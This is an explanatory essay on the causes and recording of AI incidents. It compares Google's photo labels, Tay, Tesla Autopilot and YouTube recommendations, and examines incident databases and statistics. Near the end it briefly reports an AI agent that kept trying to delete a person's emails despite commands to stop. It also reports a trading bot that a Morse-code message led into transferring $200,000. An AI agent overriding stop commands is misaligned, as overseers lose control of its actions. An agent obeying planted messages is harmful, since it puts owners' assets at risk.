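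| Too little testing before release | Probably. Former employees said too few colleagues had tried the feature. | Yes. Microsoft tested Tay but missed an easy attack. | Partly. Tesla already warned drivers about the weakness, so more tests might have revealed little. | Hardly. Elsagate grew as video makers responded to a recommender already in use. |
| Repairs that remove a function | Yes. Google blocked the label. | Yes. Microsoft withdrew Tay, and its successor refused whole subjects. | Mostly no. The 2023 recall added warnings and checks but left Autopilot available. | Partly. YouTube limited recommendations of some videos and disabled comments on others. |

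No cause clearly applies to all four cases. Google's photo labels and Tay have the most in common, since both were tested too little before release and fixed crudely afterwards. Tesla's case is closer to YouTube's, since both companies measured something other than what mattered and relied on a person who often wasn't watching.

The photo app and the recommenders differ most. Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". With perfect learning and unlimited photos, Google's app would not have labelled Alciné a gorilla. But a recommender that maximises viewing does what its engineers built it to do, and perfect learning would make it better at predicting which video a depressed teenager can't stop watching. Better data would therefore help to repair the photo app, but it could make a feed more harmful unless the company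 also changed the objective.

The same test gives a mixed result for Tesla. Perfect detection would have stopped the car before it reached the fire truck, but a perfect steering-force sensor would still have accepted a driver who held the wheel while looking at a phone. Better learning would not have helped with Tay's repeat function either, because its developers designed it to copy users' words exactly.

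Some of these events are also hard to call accidents, since the definition requires the harm to be unexpected. Tesla had warned drivers of the danger in its manual, and parents had complained about YouTube Kids two years before the Elsagate scandal. From then on, the companies were accepting a known risk, even if they thought it was small.

Amodei and colleagues also discuss designers who know how to judge a result but can't do so often. The robot in their example could ask people whether they still want an object before throwing it away, but only occasionally. YouTube has this problem with its viewer surveys, which most people never answer. Microsoft had it with Tay, because its staff could easily recognise a racist tweet but could not check every tweet Tay posted.

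Even a cause that fitted all four cases would not be proven to matter, because every one of the cases is a failure. Suppose that 80 percent of all AI products reach the public with too little testing. The chance that four products picked at random would all have this flaw is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Finding a shared cause in the four failures would mean little if the same cause were also common in products that did not fail. To check, researchers would have to compare products that failed with similar ones that did not, and no such comparison for these causes seems to be public.

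### Studies that classify incidents by cause

Larger collections rely less on a few famous cases, but their results depend on which cases the researchers include. Raji and colleagues began with a list of more than 800 cases and kept 283 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted these into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after release and false claims about what a product could do. They treat Tesla's crashes as an engineering failure, specifically a lack of safety features. They would probably have excluded a recommender that correctly predicts what a child will watch, because the technology works.

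Outsiders also seldom know the cause for certain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that one classification scheme in the AI Incident Database therefore has annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". The database has several such schemes, some for causes and some for harms, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

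MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused on purpose has risen. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the first share could also fall because other incidents, such as scams, increased faster. For example, if failures of capability or robustness rose from 50 out of 100 incidents to 80 out of 400, their share would fall from 50 to 20 percent.

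Engineers' own records list different causes from press reports. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 failures with documented root causes in systems that combine at least two AI components, such as a program that finds documents and a model that writes an answer from them. Of these failures, 38 began in searching for information, 31 in writing the answer, 29 in using outside tools and 28 in coordinating the components. A mismatch between users' questions and the stored documents, a form of distribution shift, caused about 7 percent. In another 6 percent, the system got stuck repeating itself, as Tay did when Microsoft accidentally put it back online.

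### Were the failures inevitable?

Some theorists look for the cause of an accident in the structure of a whole system instead of in one faulty part. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known such theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and each failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) contrasts these normal accidents, in which the operators can't understand what is happening, with the more common failures of a single component.

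None of the four cases clearly has both features of a normal accident, complex interactions and tight coupling. At Culver City the coupling was tight, because the driver had only three or four seconds after the vehicle ahead moved aside, but the danger was simple and Tesla had warned of it. Elsagate came from a complex interaction of video makers, advertising, autoplay and the recommender, but it developed slowly enough for YouTube to step in. The photo label was an ordinary component failure. Tay's accidental return, when it replied to itself several times a second, came closest to a normal accident, but it had a simple remedy.

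Perrow did not think that every disaster was normal in this sense. He attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion to serious failures of management, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Kroll and colleagues also stress that people usually know about the danger before a disaster but do not act on it. This describes Tesla well, since the NTSB had told the company in 2017 that steering force was a poor measure of a driver's attention. It fits Google's photo label less well, since there is no public evidence that anyone at Google foresaw the error.

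Others think Perrow's theory applies to AI more widely. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises an argument by Maas that even AI with a narrow task is prone to normal accidents, because such systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, their designers have competing objectives, and companies race each other. But races and competing objectives are matters of management, so they support Perrow's explanation of Challenger at least as well as his theory of normal accidents.

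The disagreement affects how companies should respond. If accidents are unavoidable, the safest response is to give AI less to control. If they come from bad management, companies can learn from organisations that run dangerous technology and still avoid accidents. Researchers began studying such organisations partly in reaction to Perrow. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI must together meet the standard of these organisations wherever an error could be catastrophic. This is reasonable for a power station but much harder to apply to a consumer product. A Tesla owner driving to work has no colleague to check on them and may never have read the manual.

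### The human choices behind "AI failure"

The phrase "AI failure" can obscure the human decisions that made the failure possible. Google decided how many employees would try its photo app. Tesla let drivers go ten minutes in slow traffic without touching the wheel firmly, and TikTok chose what its formula scores highly. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the reported causes of such cases are rarely purely technical and usually involve poor interaction between the system and the people around it. They discuss only a handful of cases, but the official findings on Tesla support their conclusion.

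Companies also attribute failures to human choices, usually those of their users, as Microsoft and Tesla did. Kroll and colleagues compare this with the car industry of the 1960s, which blamed crashes on the recklessness of individual drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader challenged that view, arguing that carmakers shared responsibility for road safety.

The usual reply to companies is that people will always make mistakes, and design determines which mistakes do harm. For example, Nest Labs made a smoke and carbon monoxide detector whose alarm users could switch off with a wave of the hand. Raji and colleagues describe how the company found in tests that users could also do this by accident. Nest recalled the detector in 2014. Moving a hand near an alarm is hardly a mistake, but this design made it dangerous. Similarly, a driver who looks away for three seconds may come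 to no harm if the car brakes for a stopped truck, but could be hurt if it speeds up.

This reply does not excuse every user. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people who operate a system act in good faith, which suits distracted drivers better than the people who set out to make Tay deny the Holocaust. Designers also cannot prevent every misuse at a price that customers would accept. But moral judgments do not have to divide responsibility into percentages, as courts must and as the jury did in the Benavides case, so a designer can deserve more blame without the user deserving less.

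The phrase "AI failure" is still useful for some events, since nobody at Google decided to call Alciné a gorilla.

### How many incidents are on record

The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's editors added another 148 incident numbers from May to July, ending with 1618. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, around twelve times as many.

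Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to gather news articles and language models to classify them. It groups articles about an event over only four days, so a story that returns to the news months later can become a new incident.

The monitor's total also includes many hazards, which made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. Some are only warnings, such as the December 2, 2026 entries for Elon Musk's statement that AI could threaten humanity's existence and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings.

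Mengesha and colleagues checked how many separate cases some of these entries described. They searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

There is also no agreement on whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the gorilla label and another, *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software*, for the later searches that found no apes. The OECD has a single entry, *YouTube's AI Algorithms Flood Children’s Feeds with Harmful AI-Generated Videos*, for a pattern that affects an unknown number of children. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026)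 drew on 9,705 news articles from three incident collections without first removing the overlaps, so one event could enter its data more than once.

### Why counts are not rates

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already surpassed the total for 2024, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, citing the AI Incident Database. It is tempting to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a count combines three things:

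recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

If people use chatbots three times as much, the count of reported incidents will triple even if each conversation is as safe as before. It will also rise if journalists become more interested in AI. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention, but have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate Americans' use of chatbots to talk about suicide and self-harm from any harm those conversations did. They combined figures from OpenAI with estimates of how many people use each chatbot. They counted a reply as bad if it encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

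| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of bad replies by about two-thirds, yet the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough and rely on the assumption that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT. In the researchers' model, the probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen was only about 59 percent.

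None of the four cases has good public figures for both how much the system was used and how much harm it did. Detailed mileage is missing for Tesla, and Google has not published how many errors its photo software made or how many photos of people it tried to label.

### What gets recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and an entry in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report and judge that it falls within its scope. Losses at each step multiply. If a certain kind of event has a 95 percent chance of passing each step, the chance of passing all six is

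0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

With a 70 percent chance at each step, it is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.

The percentages are invented, but they show how one kind of harm could appear in a database six times as often as another that is equally common.

The photo label and Tay failures were easy to publicize because a single screenshot was enough to understand either one, the companies were famous, and the evidence was in English on a public network. The AI Incident Database has 23 reports in its entry *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas* and 28 in *TayBot*. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for the database in March 2026, an average of about four reports per incident.

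A personalised feed leaves much less public evidence, because other people don't see the same sequence of videos and very young children don't take screenshots of what they watch. Much of the evidence on YouTube and TikTok therefore comes from researchers or journalists who looked for it.

Tesla's crashes are on record partly because companies are legally required to report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. Google had no comparable duty to report an insulting label. Newer laws on AI incidents are narrow. California's applies only to developers of the most advanced models and to events such as security breaches, catastrophic harm and loss of control, so it would cover none of the four cases. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents but does not require the authorities to pool or publish those reports.

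Near misses are even harder to find. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. The error that Google caught while testing its Nest camera became public only because someone who had worked at the company told a newspaper.

What the AI Incident Database contains also depends on the interests of a few people. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84 percent. In 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election and went back through the local news, adding a cluster of incidents from one small country. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

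### Failures unlike these four

Many recent incidents involve people who use AI to deceive others. Of the 148 incidents the database added from May to July 2026, 27 involved scams and impersonation, 25 political manipulation, and 12 sexual images or related abuse. In many of these cases, the software did what its user wanted, and the victim was someone else. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT. Another 19 of the new incidents involved errors in formal records such as court filings and news articles, many of them invented quotations or citations.

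The four cases also include no decisions that institutions make about people. Raji and colleagues report that Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Alciné, by contrast, could post a screenshot and get an answer from Google within hours. In Idaho, an automated system limited people's disability benefits, and even the officials who reviewed appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results.

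Labelling photos, holding a conversation, assisting a driver and recommending videos are all feasible tasks, even if these companies did them badly. Some other products attempt a task that no system could do. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to predict criminality from a person's face, and machine-learning researchers objected that a face offers no valid basis for such a prediction.

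AI agents, which act on their own in people's accounts and computers, can cause damage that is hard to reverse. Atherton lists a February 2026 incident in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI safety director at Meta despite commands to stop. In May, an X user reportedly sent a message in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens.

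Slow harms that affect many people a little are the least likely to appear in any of these collections. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring program that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No individual can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the program without anyone having named the problem.
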